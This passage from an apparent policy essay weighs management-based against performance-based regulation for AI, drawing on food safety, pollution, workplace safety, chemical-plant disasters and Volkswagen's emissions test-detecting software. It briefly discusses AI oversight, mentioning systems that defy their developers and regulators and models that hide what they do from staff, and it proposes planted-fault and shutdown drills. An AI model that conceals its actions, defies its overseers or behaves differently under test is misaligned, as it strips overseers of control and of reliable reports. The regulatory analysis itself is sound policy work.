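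Private auditors can supplement the regulator's staff, but an auditor has a reason to be lenient when the firm it audits chooses and pays it, so officials have to supervise the auditors as well as the firms.

### Means and ends, narrow and broad

A related scheme, from the US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), classifies rules by whether they prescribe means or ends, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem (narrow) or the whole problem (broad). Technology-based rules prescribe narrow means, performance-based rules usually prescribe narrow ends, and management-based rules prescribe broad means. Rules that prescribe broad ends include liability for accidents and general duties, such as keeping a workplace free of recognised hazards. Coglianese sat on the committee that wrote the study, so the scheme refines his earlier work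 more than it independently confirms it.

The study found that regulators usually mix these types. American pipeline operators must protect steel pipes from corrosion by a specified method, keep the pressure below a limit set by a formula, and write their own programme to prevent damage from nearby digging. Corrosion is well understood and has a standard remedy, while the risk from digging depends on who lives and works near the pipe.

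### The case for managing AI this way

Coglianese and Crum place AI in the bottom right cell of the table. AI systems differ in their uses, internal design and training data, all of which change quickly. A rule about design can therefore miss its purpose. If a regulator banned the use of race as a variable, for instance, a model could still learn to discriminate by using postcodes. Performance standards are also hard to apply, because the harmful results of a general-purpose system can be too numerous or too hard to define for an outsider to monitor them all.

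This argument is most convincing for AI as a whole, which includes film recommendations as well as cancer screening. Frontier developers are a much smaller group who train broadly similar models in similar ways, and they probably differ less from one another than food processors do. They still fit the cell, but mainly because their methods change fast and each model has many uses.

Coglianese and Crum accept that performance tests could suit some AI systems better than management-based rules. An AI-assisted car brake, for example, could take the same test as any other brake. They also accept narrow prescriptive rules alongside a management-based one where the risk is specific and the remedy is clear. A regulation might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. The developer would still have to look for dangers that no such rule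 covers.

They leave three questions open, one of which is when the rule should apply. Besides the tests described earlier, which are based on comparable human work and the worst possible outcome, they would compare an AI system's mistakes with those of the people who now do the job.

Another question is what the rule should require. It could require documentation, staff training, audits or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Coglianese and Crum would demand more for systems with a wide range of tasks or a bad record. They also distinguish between a firm with harmful aims, a firm with acceptable aims that trains its system towards the wrong objective, and a system that defies both the firm and the regulator. A required plan probably helps most in the second case, since an honest firm would want to find its mistake. Against a defiant system, the plan's value depends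 on how well staff can stop the system.

Finally, the human's role could be to audit a system and disclose the findings, guide its training, or work alongside it. For example, radiologists' eye movements can help teach a model which parts of an X-ray matter, so that it doesn't rely on irrelevant details such as a timestamp. Under the rule Coglianese and Crum have in mind, a firm would have to consider such training and explain its choice, but would not necessarily have to adopt it.

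An example from Coglianese and Crum shows why a plan that includes a human may not be enough. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. A reviewer could also have asked for evidence that someone with nothing to do for hours will be alert enough to take over in five seconds.

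### The measurement dilemma

A duty to demonstrate oversight would combine two types of rule. The developer would need a management system, with people who watch the AI, procedures for stepping in, and records. It would also have to prove that those people can detect and stop harmful behaviour. Ordinary management-based rules do not require such proof. The National Academies note that these rules do not oblige firms to show a reduction in major accidents, which would be particularly difficult for disasters that are already rare.

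The combination has precedents. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the same study, gives an example of a narrow performance rule: a duty to demonstrate that everyone can leave a building within a set time. A duty to demonstrate that staff can shut down an AI system within a set time would be much the same. The chapter classes safety-case rules as management-based. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British and Norwegian offshore operators must argue convincingly that their plans will work, which requires more than having a plan but less than proving a result.

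Requiring both a plan and a proven result creates a dilemma. If officials can measure whether oversight works, they can set a performance standard, for instance that staff must catch 95 out of 100 planted faults and halt the system within a minute, and let the developer decide how to meet it. The required plan would then add little. If nobody can measure whether oversight works, the developer has little to offer as proof except the plan itself, and officials have to judge whether it sounds convincing. Coglianese and Lazer described a version of this problem in 2003, warning that the conditions that make other rules impractical may also make it hard for the government to say what good management is.

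Making the developer do the measuring helps, because the developer can run tests that an agency could not, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. A rule that sets a result and makes the firm prove it has achieved that result is still a performance-based rule. The National Academies list who must prove performance as one of the ordinary choices in designing such a rule.

A better answer is that officials can often measure part of a result. Nobody can observe the tank's yearly chance of rupture, but an inspector can time an emergency shutdown drill and test whether the relief valve opens at the right pressure. These tests could not replace the plan, because a tank could pass both and still rupture for a reason nobody tested. But they can show that a plan is bad. If the plan allows five minutes for the drill and it takes forty, the firm has to change something.

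American meat regulation works on this principle. Plants must follow a food-safety plan, and the Department of Agriculture also tests samples of meat for salmonella. Coglianese and Lazer argue that testing alone would not be enough, because it covers a limited number of samples and plants must sometimes ship meat before the laboratory results arrive. Similarly, the National Academies say that in industries such as offshore oil, records of near misses may not track major accidents closely enough to serve as enforceable targets, but can help officials and firms judge whether a safety programme is working.

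An AI regulator could use planted faults and shutdown drills in the same way. If a developer's staff miss half the planted faults, its oversight is poor, however good the plan looks on paper, but catching every one shows only that they can catch the kinds of fault the testers thought of. Such tests therefore give a regulator better grounds for rejecting a plan than for approving one. They reduce the dilemma but do not remove it, because the official still has to judge the developer's reasoning on everything the tests leave out.

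The partial measures also have to be relevant to the danger. The National Academies observe that offshore regulators can reduce everyday worker injuries without much effect on the risk of explosions, which have different causes. Norway's offshore regulator combines several kinds of safety data into an index of major-accident risk, but major accidents are too rare for anyone to verify the index's accuracy. AI developers could also measure the wrong thing by testing oversight on easy faults. Staff who reliably catch a model's invoice errors may still fail to notice when a model is hiding what it does.

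## What required management plans have achieved

According to the fourth premise, rules that make firms manage their own risks have worked where firms differ widely. Researchers have studied such rules at juice makers, factories that use toxic chemicals and ordinary workplaces, and American chemical plants have operated under them for more than thirty years. The measured results are mostly positive but modest, and they depend heavily on what inspectors do once a firm has written its plan.

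Accidents can fall after a new rule for reasons unrelated to it, so researchers usually look for a comparison group that the rule did not cover. If illnesses from juice fell by 600 a year after a rule on juice, while illnesses from similar foods fell by 100, a researcher would credit the rule with the other 500. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that illnesses from juice and from the other foods would have followed the same trend without the rule.

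### Fruit juice

In 1996 unpasteurised apple juice carrying a dangerous strain of *E. coli* sickened dozens of people in North America and killed a child. Buzby and Crutchfield, of the US Department of Agriculture, single out this outbreak as a reason regulators began to examine the safety of juice. In 1998 the FDA proposed two rules. The agency finalised the first within months, requiring a warning label on untreated juice. The second became FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001), which required processors to use a seven-step planning method called HACCP.

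1. Analyse the hazards. Apples that have lain on the ground may carry *E. coli* from animal droppings. Rotting apples can contain patulin, a toxin that mould produces, and a bottling line can leave broken glass in the juice.
2. Find the critical control points, which are the steps where the company can remove a hazard or make it acceptably small. Heating kills *E. coli* but leaves most of the patulin, so the company needs one control point at the pasteuriser and another where workers sort the fruit.
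3. Set a limit for each point, such as at least 71°C for six seconds in the pasteuriser.
4. Monitor each point, for instance with a sensor that records the temperature continuously.
5. Plan the response to a missed limit. If the temperature drops to 66°C, a valve might send the juice back for reheating while a worker sets aside any bottles already filled.
6. Verify that the system works, by testing the thermometer against an accurate one, reviewing the logs and checking that the whole plan still controls the hazards.
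7. Keep records, so that an inspector can compare what happened with what the plan required.

The company makes most of these decisions itself, as under any management-based rule. But the juice rule also includes a performance standard, which requires the treatment to reduce the most resistant germ of concern by a factor of at least 100,000. If a litre of raw juice contained 1,000 harmful bacteria, a reduction of that size would leave an average of about one in every hundred litres. The processor can use heat, ultraviolet light or high pressure, provided the treatment meets the standard.

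Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, applied difference-in-differences to illness and outbreak data that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected from 1998 to 2008. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice, and concluded that its benefits compared well with its estimated cost.

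The range is narrow, but the data behind it are uneven because juice outbreaks are uncommon and a single one can make hundreds of people ill, as one from unpasteurised orange juice did in 1999. With only about four years of data from before the rule, a few large outbreaks can make the baseline look worse than normal.

The FDA finished the warning label rule in July 1998, so nearly all the study's "before" data come from years when bottles already carried the label. The label is therefore a less likely explanation for the later decline, though it could still account for some of it if shoppers or producers reacted slowly.

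It is harder to say how much of the decline came from planning and how much from the required cut in germs. According to ProFood World's *Juice warnings, not pasteurization*, the FDA estimated that only about 2% of the juice sold in the United States, or 5 million gallons, would need the label. The other 98% was already treated to kill germs. For the producers of that juice, the plan was the main change. Producers of raw juice had to write a plan and start killing germs, and the second requirement probably made far more difference to their customers.

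If most illnesses came from raw juice, as the best-known outbreaks did, then most of the credit belongs to the performance standard. Planning still contributes something, because monitoring lets a company detect when its pasteuriser is running too cool to protect anyone. A comparison with seafood might help separate the two effects, because the FDA has required HACCP plans from seafood processors since 1997 without requiring a uniform reduction in germs. Evidence from meat would not, because American meat plants also faced salmonella standards.

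The rule bound large processors from January 2002, small ones from January 2003 and very small ones from January 2004, so the study's data include only about five years in which the whole rule was in force. A farm that presses apples for a few weeks each autumn has fewer litres than a large processor over which to spread the cost of a pasteuriser. Some farms may have stopped making juice, or sold it directly to customers, since the rule exempts retailers that make and sell their own. Illnesses would fall if risky producers left the market, even if planning had not made anyone better at managing risk.

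The juice rule comes closer to requiring demonstrated oversight than the other rules in this comparison. A processor must have grounds for believing that its treatment achieves the 100,000-fold cut, and a laboratory can test this by adding a known quantity of harmless bacteria and counting the survivors. The encouraging result therefore comes from an industry where the firm can measure the most important part of the outcome.

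### Toxic releases

Laws like the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act come closer to showing the effect of planning alone, because they generally neither limit a factory's releases nor require it to carry out its plan.

In the 1990s, 14 states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using Toxics Release Inventory records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The inventory is a public federal database to which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Plants under these planning laws reduced their total releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards.

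Legal scholars who cite the study usually put the extra decline at about 30%, and note that it had faded about six years after a state adopted its law. The effect may have faded because managers found the cheap savings, such as a solvent that workers were wasting, when they wrote a factory's first plan, and had less to find later. Managers may also have put real effort into the first plan and copied it afterwards. The policy lesson depends on the explanation, because the law has achieved its purpose if the cheap savings have run out, but has stopped working if managers are just copying old plans.

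States chose whether to adopt planning laws, and those that did may also have had stricter inspectors or voters who cared more about pollution. Bennear compared changes over time instead of levels, which accounts for fixed differences between states but not for a rise in environmental concern that might have led to both the law and cleaner factories.

Another doubt is whether the requirement to plan was what mattered. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), a Brandeis University study, followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 to examine a broader set of state pollution-prevention programmes, including advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. These programmes reduced a factory's average yearly releases by 11% to 15%, even though none of those six measures requires a factory to write a plan.

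Some of the benefit Bennear found may therefore have come from help that states offered alongside the planning laws. Massachusetts, for example, set up a technical assistance office and a research institute under the same statute that required the plans. A factory that cut its releases after a visit from a state engineer would count as a success for the planning law.

Bui and Kapon also found that knowledge spread between factories in the same industry, even across state lines. This could instead make Bennear's estimate too low. If a paint factory in a state without a planning law learned a cleaner method from one in a state with such a law, both would improve, and comparing them would miss part of the law's effect.

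A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of these programmes. In an earlier draft of the same research, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011), average releases were more than 39% lower after a state adopted its programme. Once Bui allowed for other differences, the programmes accounted for a decline of about 12%, or about 30,000 pounds a year for a factory with average releases of roughly 252,000 pounds.

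The effect was 24% in states that acted before the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 and 5% in those that acted later. The early states more often offered technical help and grants, while the later ones relied more on fees and penalties. Factories in the later states may also have learned the easy methods from elsewhere before their own state acted. A government that adopts a successful programme should therefore not expect an effect of the same size.

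The draft also credits the 1990 Act with a decline of 65% to 76%, but this estimate deserves much less weight. The Act applied to the whole country at once, so there were no uncovered factories to compare, and the estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed from 1990 onwards.

All these studies rely on factories' own reports of their pollution, most of which regulators could not confirm. In Bui's draft, filing fees tended to raise reported releases, perhaps because factories had begun to report more fully. Bui and Kapon found that fees and penalties had a detectable effect on reported releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

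### California workplaces

California applied the planning approach to almost every employer, from oil refineries to dental offices. Its Injury and Illness Prevention Program, in force since July 1991, requires an employer to write a safety programme and put someone in charge of it. The employer must also look for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries, and train workers. Most American workplace safety rules each cover a single hazard, such as falls or unguarded machines.

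*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), from the research organisation RAND, was the first evaluation of the rule. It covered manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, but left out farming and construction, two of the most dangerous industries, because the available injury data did not suit the analysis.

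The researchers separated two kinds of violation that official statistics often combine. An inspector could cite an employer for the general failure to have a written programme, or for a failure of substance, such as not training workers or not investigating accidents. The researchers then asked whether employers cited for each kind had a worse injury record before the inspection, and whether that record improved afterwards. The shares of inspections in the table come from Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), which carried RAND's announcement of the results.

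| What the inspector cited under this rule | Share of inspections | Injury record before the inspection | Injury rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 75% | Basis for comparison | Basis for comparison |
| Only the lack of a written programme | About 20% | Better | No effect found |
| A failure of substance, such as training | About 5% | Worse | Fell by more than 20% |

In two of the study's three data sets, employers without the required document had better safety records than employers with no violation at all. Many of the employers without the document were small, non-union businesses that an inspector was visiting for the first time, so its absence may have been a sign of an informal workplace rather than a dangerous one. An inspector who checked only for the document therefore learned little about where people would get hurt.

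According to senior officials whom the researchers interviewed, inspectors often asked only whether the employer had a written programme. The result is paper compliance, in which a firm produces the required documents without changing what it does. The inspector would record that the firm had complied, though its workers would be no safer.

When inspectors did look further, injuries fell. Some had come because of an accident, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next, whatever the inspector does. The researchers therefore separately analysed the inspections not prompted by accidents. Injury rates still fell by 22% in the following year, and by 44% after citations for inadequate training.

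Those findings come from a federal survey of injury rates, mainly at workplaces with at least 40 employees. A second source, the injury reports that California insurers send to the state, showed no effect, but it had large gaps because nobody was penalized for failing to report. The third source averages each firm's losses over three years, so it changes too slowly to be used for this test. The main result therefore depends on the federal survey alone, which is the better of the two usable sources but still relies on employers to record their own workers' injuries.

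The cause of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. An inspector who asks about training is probably more thorough in general, and may frighten the managers or notice other hazards. The study is good evidence that the rule and a probing inspection work together, but weaker evidence that the rule would be as effective without one.

For a workplace of 100 people, the decline is about one fewer injury a year. RAND values preventing an injury at $15,000 to $50,000, so this is a good return on an afternoon of an inspector's time. The average penalty for having no written programme was $150.

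A rule can work where inspectors enforce it but have little effect statewide. California's safety agency inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of the state's more than 700,000 workplaces a year. If 5% of those inspections found a substantive failure, the rule produced its measured benefit at 400 to 500 workplaces a year. So it is not surprising that Mendeloff and colleagues found no improvement in the state's rate of workplace deaths compared with the rest of the country.

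The threat of inspection did little to improve compliance among employers who had not yet been inspected. Employers usually corrected violations after an inspector cited them, but inspectors on a first visit found violations as often in 2007 as in 1993. Many employers either had not heard of the rule or did not expect to be penalised for ignoring it. Small businesses had complained from the start that they lacked the expertise to write a programme, and in 1993 the legislature cut the paperwork for those with fewer than 20 employees and suspended penalties for new businesses for a year. Those changes reduced the burden of the rule, but the number of violations per inspection stayed about the same.

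Evidence from a voluntary program in Pennsylvania supports the same conclusion. Since 1994 the state has let firms pay 5% less for injury insurance if they set up a safety committee of managers and workers that meets certain standards. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) matched participating firms with others that had been about equally likely to join, and found that injuries fell no faster at the participating firms.

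The researchers then compared firms within a group of participants that auditors had examined. Those that complied well had improved more than those that complied badly, and the 2010 journal version of the study links the improvement to training for committee members. The programme as a whole showed no effect because so many firms had skipped this or another requirement. This comparison is weaker than the Californian one, since firms that follow the rules carefully may be those that care about safety anyway. But the discount gave firms a reason to say they had a committee, and someone had to visit to find out whether it did anything.

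### Chemical plants

The studies so far measure common harms, such as cuts, infections and routine releases. Legislators worried about advanced AI often fear rare disasters, for which the chemical industry is a closer comparison. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress ordered two federal agencies to write rules on major chemical accidents.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the first rule, called process safety management, in 1992 to protect workers. A refinery must collect information on its chemicals and equipment, study what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train its staff and contractors, and maintain its equipment. It must also investigate accidents and near misses and audit its compliance every three years.

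One requirement, management of change, exists because small changes can make a safe plant dangerous. Before the refinery replaces a valve with a different type or moves a building, for example, staff have to consider how the change could affect safety and update the procedures. Otherwise, a plan that was right when it was written can become wrong without anyone deciding to take a risk.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the second rule in 1996. Its risk management programme is meant mainly to protect people outside the plant. A plant has to work out the worst release it could have, review its past accidents, prepare for emergencies with local responders, and send the agency a summary of its plan. Few requirements apply to a process that has had no recent accident with effects outside the plant and whose worst release would not reach a home or school. The most dangerous processes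 have to meet requirements nearly identical to OSHA's.

It is hard to tell whether required management plans have reduced accidents. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* notes that the EPA cites a decline in the accidents that plants must report under its programme. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that releases that injured or killed people recently rose by nearly 50%. Both could be true, since the EPA's count includes reportable accidents that hurt no one, and the periods may differ. Neither trend isolates the effect of the rules, because they covered dangerous plants nationwide and left no similar group for comparison.

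Without a good comparison, individual accidents get more weight than they should, but they can show how a plan fails. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. The refinery was subject to process safety management and had hazard studies, written procedures and a system for managing change.

Workers were restarting a unit that separates petrol ingredients in a tall tower. They kept adding liquid without letting enough out. An instrument showed the level falling while it was rising far above the safe range, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed into an old venting system that was open to the air, and the vapour exploded.

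The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the written start-up procedure differed from normal practice. Operators often filled the tower higher than the procedure allowed because they had learned that a low level could damage equipment. The people who died were in or near temporary trailers that the refinery had placed close to the unit for contractors. Staff had reviewed the trailers under the management-of-change process and noted that the location needed further study, but people moved in before anyone completed that study.

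The process that should have prevented the deaths had raised the right question, but nobody made sure that the refinery answered it before putting people in danger. Inspectors were unlikely to notice the omission. The board found that in the ten years before the explosion OSHA had done only nine of its most thorough process safety inspections in the industries it had targeted, and none at a refinery. OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007.

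The explosion shows that a plant can have every required part of a safety system and still run in a way the system was supposed to prevent. One explosion is not enough to conclude that the rule failed overall, because nobody can count the explosions it prevented.

The EPA has since changed its position repeatedly on how much to require. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) states that most of a stricter 2017 rule never took effect. The agency withdrew or weakened much of that rule in 2019, restored many of its requirements in 2024, and began reconsidering them in March 2025. In February 2026 it proposed to remove or reduce many of the 2024 requirements, and it later extended the comment period to 11 May. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm summary, still described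 the changes as a proposal.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) argues that the agency should remove burdens where no specific data show that the requirements reduce accidents. This would be a fair test for common, minor accidents, but it can be nearly impossible to pass for rare ones, such as a tank rupture. A regulator that accepted this test for AI would have to wait for several disasters before it could justify a rule to prevent them.

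One requirement at risk is an outside audit after a plant has had an accident. The EPA has proposed either ending the requirement at once or keeping a modified version for ten years. The audits account for $2 million to $8 million of the roughly $235 million to $242 million a year that the whole proposal is expected to save, so checking whether a troubled plant follows its plan is one of the cheaper things the government could require. Most of the savings would come from other changes, mainly no longer making plants adopt certain safer technologies.

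### Looking past the document

To keep firms from complying only on paper, an agency could drop its rules on particular hazards and judge each firm's safety programme as a whole. Mendeloff and colleagues see several dangers in this. Inspectors may find it hard to tell a good programme from one that only sounds good, and some firms will learn to produce the appearance of a programme. Employers would also lose the useful information about precautions that specific rules give them.

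The researchers prefer to connect individual hazards to the employer's safety programme. An inspector who finds a saw without a guard would normally cite the employer and have the guard fitted. Under their approach, the inspector would also ask how the programme had let this happen, including when someone last surveyed the workshop and why that person did not notice the saw. The survey may have been careless, or there may never have been one, in which case the workshop probably has other hazards too.

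British inspectors already work in roughly this way, using the risk assessment that employers there must carry out. The method takes longer, so an agency with the same staff would visit fewer workplaces, but the effect of each visit might last longer. Ordinary inspections that end in a penalty seem to reduce injuries for only a year or two, and improving a firm's habits could in principle do more than fixing an unsafe saw. Mendeloff and colleagues regard this as plausible but far from certain. To settle the question, an agency would have to assign the two kinds of inspection at random and track injuries, which nobody has yet done.

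The approach has to start from a visible fault. Such faults are easier to find in a workshop than in a plant whose main danger is an explosion every few decades, but even there everyday records can reveal one. At Texas City, operators had filled the tower too high during most of its start-ups in the previous five years, and the refinery's own instruments had recorded it. The start-up procedure looked reasonable on paper, but an inspector who compared it with the logs would have seen, years before the explosion, that operators were not following it.

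## What performance standards have achieved

A firm under a planning rule can write a sound procedure and then not follow it, as happened at Texas City. A performance standard should avoid this problem because officials check the result, but the record is mixed. American paper mills all but eliminated a toxic by-product of bleaching under one such standard, while Volkswagen, under another, sold cars that passed the official emissions test but exceeded the limit on the road.

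### What a standard needs

A city that limits noise from nightclubs needs something to measure, such as decibels at the nearest bedroom window. Officials have to take the reading on a Saturday night, because one taken on a Tuesday afternoon would be useless. The fine also has to outweigh what a club gains by ignoring the limit. If turning the music down costs a club $2,000 a week in lost trade and inspectors visit one week in fifty, any fine below $100,000 leaves the club better off, on average, ignoring the limit.

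American presidents of both parties have told agencies to prefer performance standards. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, found that the reasons for this preference were still largely theoretical. He also pointed out that the standards vary widely in how precisely they define the required result and how close that result is to the harm. One standard's success is therefore weak evidence that another will work.

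### Paper mills

Mills bleach pulp to make white paper. Using chlorine on pulp from the common kraft process, which separates wood fibres with chemicals, produced chloroform, furans and traces of highly toxic dioxin. In 1998 the EPA issued the Cluster Rule, which limited the industry's air and water pollution together. The agency estimated that 155 mills would have to meet strict air limits, and 96 of those strict water limits as well.

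*Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2015) followed about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009. It used difference-in-differences, with pulp mills outside the strict limits as the comparison group. The table shows the results for mills under both sets of limits, with a range where two statistical methods produced different estimates.

| Pollutant | Fall the EPA predicted | Fall the study estimated |
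|---|---|---|
| Chloroform released to air | 99% | 99% |
| Chloroform released to water | 99% | 96% |
| Toxic air pollutants | 59% | 17% to 30% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 49% | 36% to 58% |
| Particles | 37% | No significant change |

The chloroform result matched the regulator's forecast unusually closely, but not all of the reduction can be credited to the rule. The study's year-by-year estimates imply that a typical mill cut its chloroform releases to air by almost 99% between 1991 and 2000. The air limits took effect in April 2001, although some mills had met their new water limits a little earlier. Because the study compares the years before and after the rule, its estimated effect includes reductions that mills made well in advance.

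Some mills probably acted early because they expected the rule, which the EPA had proposed in 1993. Others were under pressure from elsewhere. By 1991, 36 states had adopted standards for dioxin, and 88 of 98 plants in one survey faced limits on discharging it. Dioxin discharges fell from 70 grams a year in 1992 to 15 in 1995, though the EPA expected the rule itself to cut them by only 11 grams. Gray and Shadbegian suggest that the rule's direct effect may have been mostly to make the slowest mills cut their discharges. That effect is still useful, since firms that act early may regret it if their slower competitors never have to act.

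It is also debatable how far this was a performance standard. The 1993 proposal would have made mills stop using elemental chlorine and expand particular methods of removing lignin, the substance that makes pulp brown, before bleaching. The final rule dropped the requirement for those methods and set limits instead. Some companies that had already installed the equipment asked the EPA to reward them for it. But the EPA derived the limits from what the best available technology could achieve, so mills had fairly few methods to choose from. It also required them to write plans for preventing spills of pulping chemicals.

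Letting mills choose how to comply may have saved money. Gray and Shadbegian cite earlier research that found the EPA's forecast of capital costs was 30% to 100% too high. Possible reasons included flexible ways to comply and mill closures, but the research could not determine which reason mattered most.

Chloroform was an unusually good target because it comes mainly from one step in the process, so a mill that changes its bleach removes nearly all of it. Particles and other toxic gases come from several parts of a mill, including the boilers, and the same rule reduced them much less.

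### Salmonella in meat

The 1996 rule that made American meat plants write HACCP plans also set performance standards for salmonella. Inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, took samples of a plant's finished raw meat and counted how many contained the bacteria. The agency based the pass mark for each product on the national average. For ground beef, the pass mark was 7.5% of samples. If a plant failed three series of tests in a row, the agency would suspend inspection, and a plant cannot legally sell meat that has not passed inspection.

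In *Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision*, Glickman (2000) credited the standard with reducing salmonella on raw meat and poultry by up to 50% and said that virtually all plants had met it. He was responding to a defeat in court and had reason to present the programme favourably. The HACCP plans began at the same time and may account for part of the decline.

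The defeat came from Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef. In the first series of tests, 47% of its samples contained salmonella. In the second, 20.8% did, although the company said its own parallel samples showed only 7.5%. Five weeks into the third series, FSIS warned the company that it was about to fail again. Supreme Beef promised to meet the standard within 180 days but did not explain how. It sued on the day the agency planned to withdraw its inspectors.

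Supreme Beef argued that the bacteria had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought. It won, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the decision in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. versus United States Department of Agriculture* (2001). The statute let the department act against meat prepared in "insanitary conditions" that may have "rendered" it harmful. The judges read "rendered" to mean that the harmful change had to happen inside the plant. The department tested only the finished meat, not the incoming meat, so it could not show that the plant had made the meat worse.

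One grinder might buy beef with salmonella in 40% of samples, treat it to bring the rate down to 20%, and still fail the standard. Another might buy beef with a rate of 1%, raise it to 6% through dirty equipment, and pass.

The department replied that a plant chooses its suppliers and should match its precautions to the meat it buys. That is sensible from the point of view of people who eat the meat, since salmonella from a supplier is as dangerous as salmonella from a dirty machine. The judges held that the statute did not authorize the department to require this. They also relied on an older view that salmonella does not by itself make raw meat injurious, because normal cooking kills it. Congress could have overcome these objections by giving the department authority over the finished product. Even then, it would have been hard to prove from a bad result that a particular plant was at fault.

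The ruling ended the department's power to close plants for exceeding the standard, as CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. FSIS still tests poultry, but it now uses failures mainly to prompt closer review. According to FSIS (2024), the results help it decide which plants' food-safety systems to evaluate in depth first.

Cleaner samples have not clearly led to fewer illnesses. According to FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry*, the number of chicken samples with salmonella fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021 without a demonstrable fall in infections. The agency estimates that salmonella from all sources makes more than 1.3 million Americans ill each year, a rate that has barely changed in two decades. That total could hide a fall in illnesses from chicken if illnesses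 from other foods rose. The measure is also crude, because a sample counts as positive whether it holds a few bacteria or many thousands, and whether the strain is mild or dangerous. Plants could therefore halve their positive samples and still ship most of the meat that makes people ill.

In August 2024 FSIS proposed a framework for raw poultry that would have dealt with several of these weaknesses. Certain products would have been treated as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if their salmonella exceeded a set level and included particular strains. Plants would also have had to take samples early in processing and again after chilling, to show how the bacteria changed. The agency withdrew the proposal in April 2025, after receiving 7,089 comments, most of them from letter-writing campaigns (Federal Register, 2025). The most disputed issues included the cost to small producers and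 whether the agency had the legal authority to set such standards.

A voluntary pilot followed in June 2026. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) explains that poultry plants can join by measuring salmonella throughout their process, or by adding a control step that is supported by the scientific literature and shown to work in their own plant. FSIS also plans to judge plants over a period that could be as short as 13 weeks, instead of the current 52, according to the National Chicken Council's *FSIS Launches Salmonella Biomapping Pilot for Poultry Processing Establishments* (2026). The shorter period would reveal a sudden rise in salmonella much sooner. If 5% of a plant's samples were positive for 39 weeks and 20% for the next 13, its 52-week average would be under 9%, which would pass a limit of 10%, but its average for the latest 13 weeks would be twice that limit.

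Critics want the USDA to prohibit salmonella rather than measure it better. Marler, in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, argues that the agency already knows enough to declare salmonella an adulterant. But a prohibition with a strict numerical limit needs a test that is reliable at low levels of contamination, and that has also proved difficult. The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* (2026) reports that the department now rejects some test methods it once accepted for certain chicken products because they produce too many false positives, especially at low levels of contamination.

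### Cars that recognised the test

A laboratory tests a car's emissions by running the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Every car follows the same schedule, which makes the results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected when they were being tested for emissions. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, it used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. A car being tested on rollers speeds up and slows down without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. When the signals matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a setting that favoured power and fuel economy and let out far more nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

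On the road, the cars emitted up to about 2.8 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, about 40 times the legal limit of 0.07 grams. American law already prohibited "defeat devices" of this kind, but for nearly seven years nobody caught Volkswagen using one. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the discovery came only after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

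The EPA had seen a very similar case in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test at more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how the makers programmed engines to pass the test but to save fuel and pollute more after some time on the open road. The engines emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The makers denied that they had installed defeat devices and settled in 1998 for $83 million, at the time the EPA's largest settlement of its kind. That is less than $83 for each excess ton, though the makers also had to spend money on cleaner engines. Volkswagen had to pay far more, $14.7 billion in one judgment alone, but a company that expects never to be caught may ignore even a penalty of that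 size.

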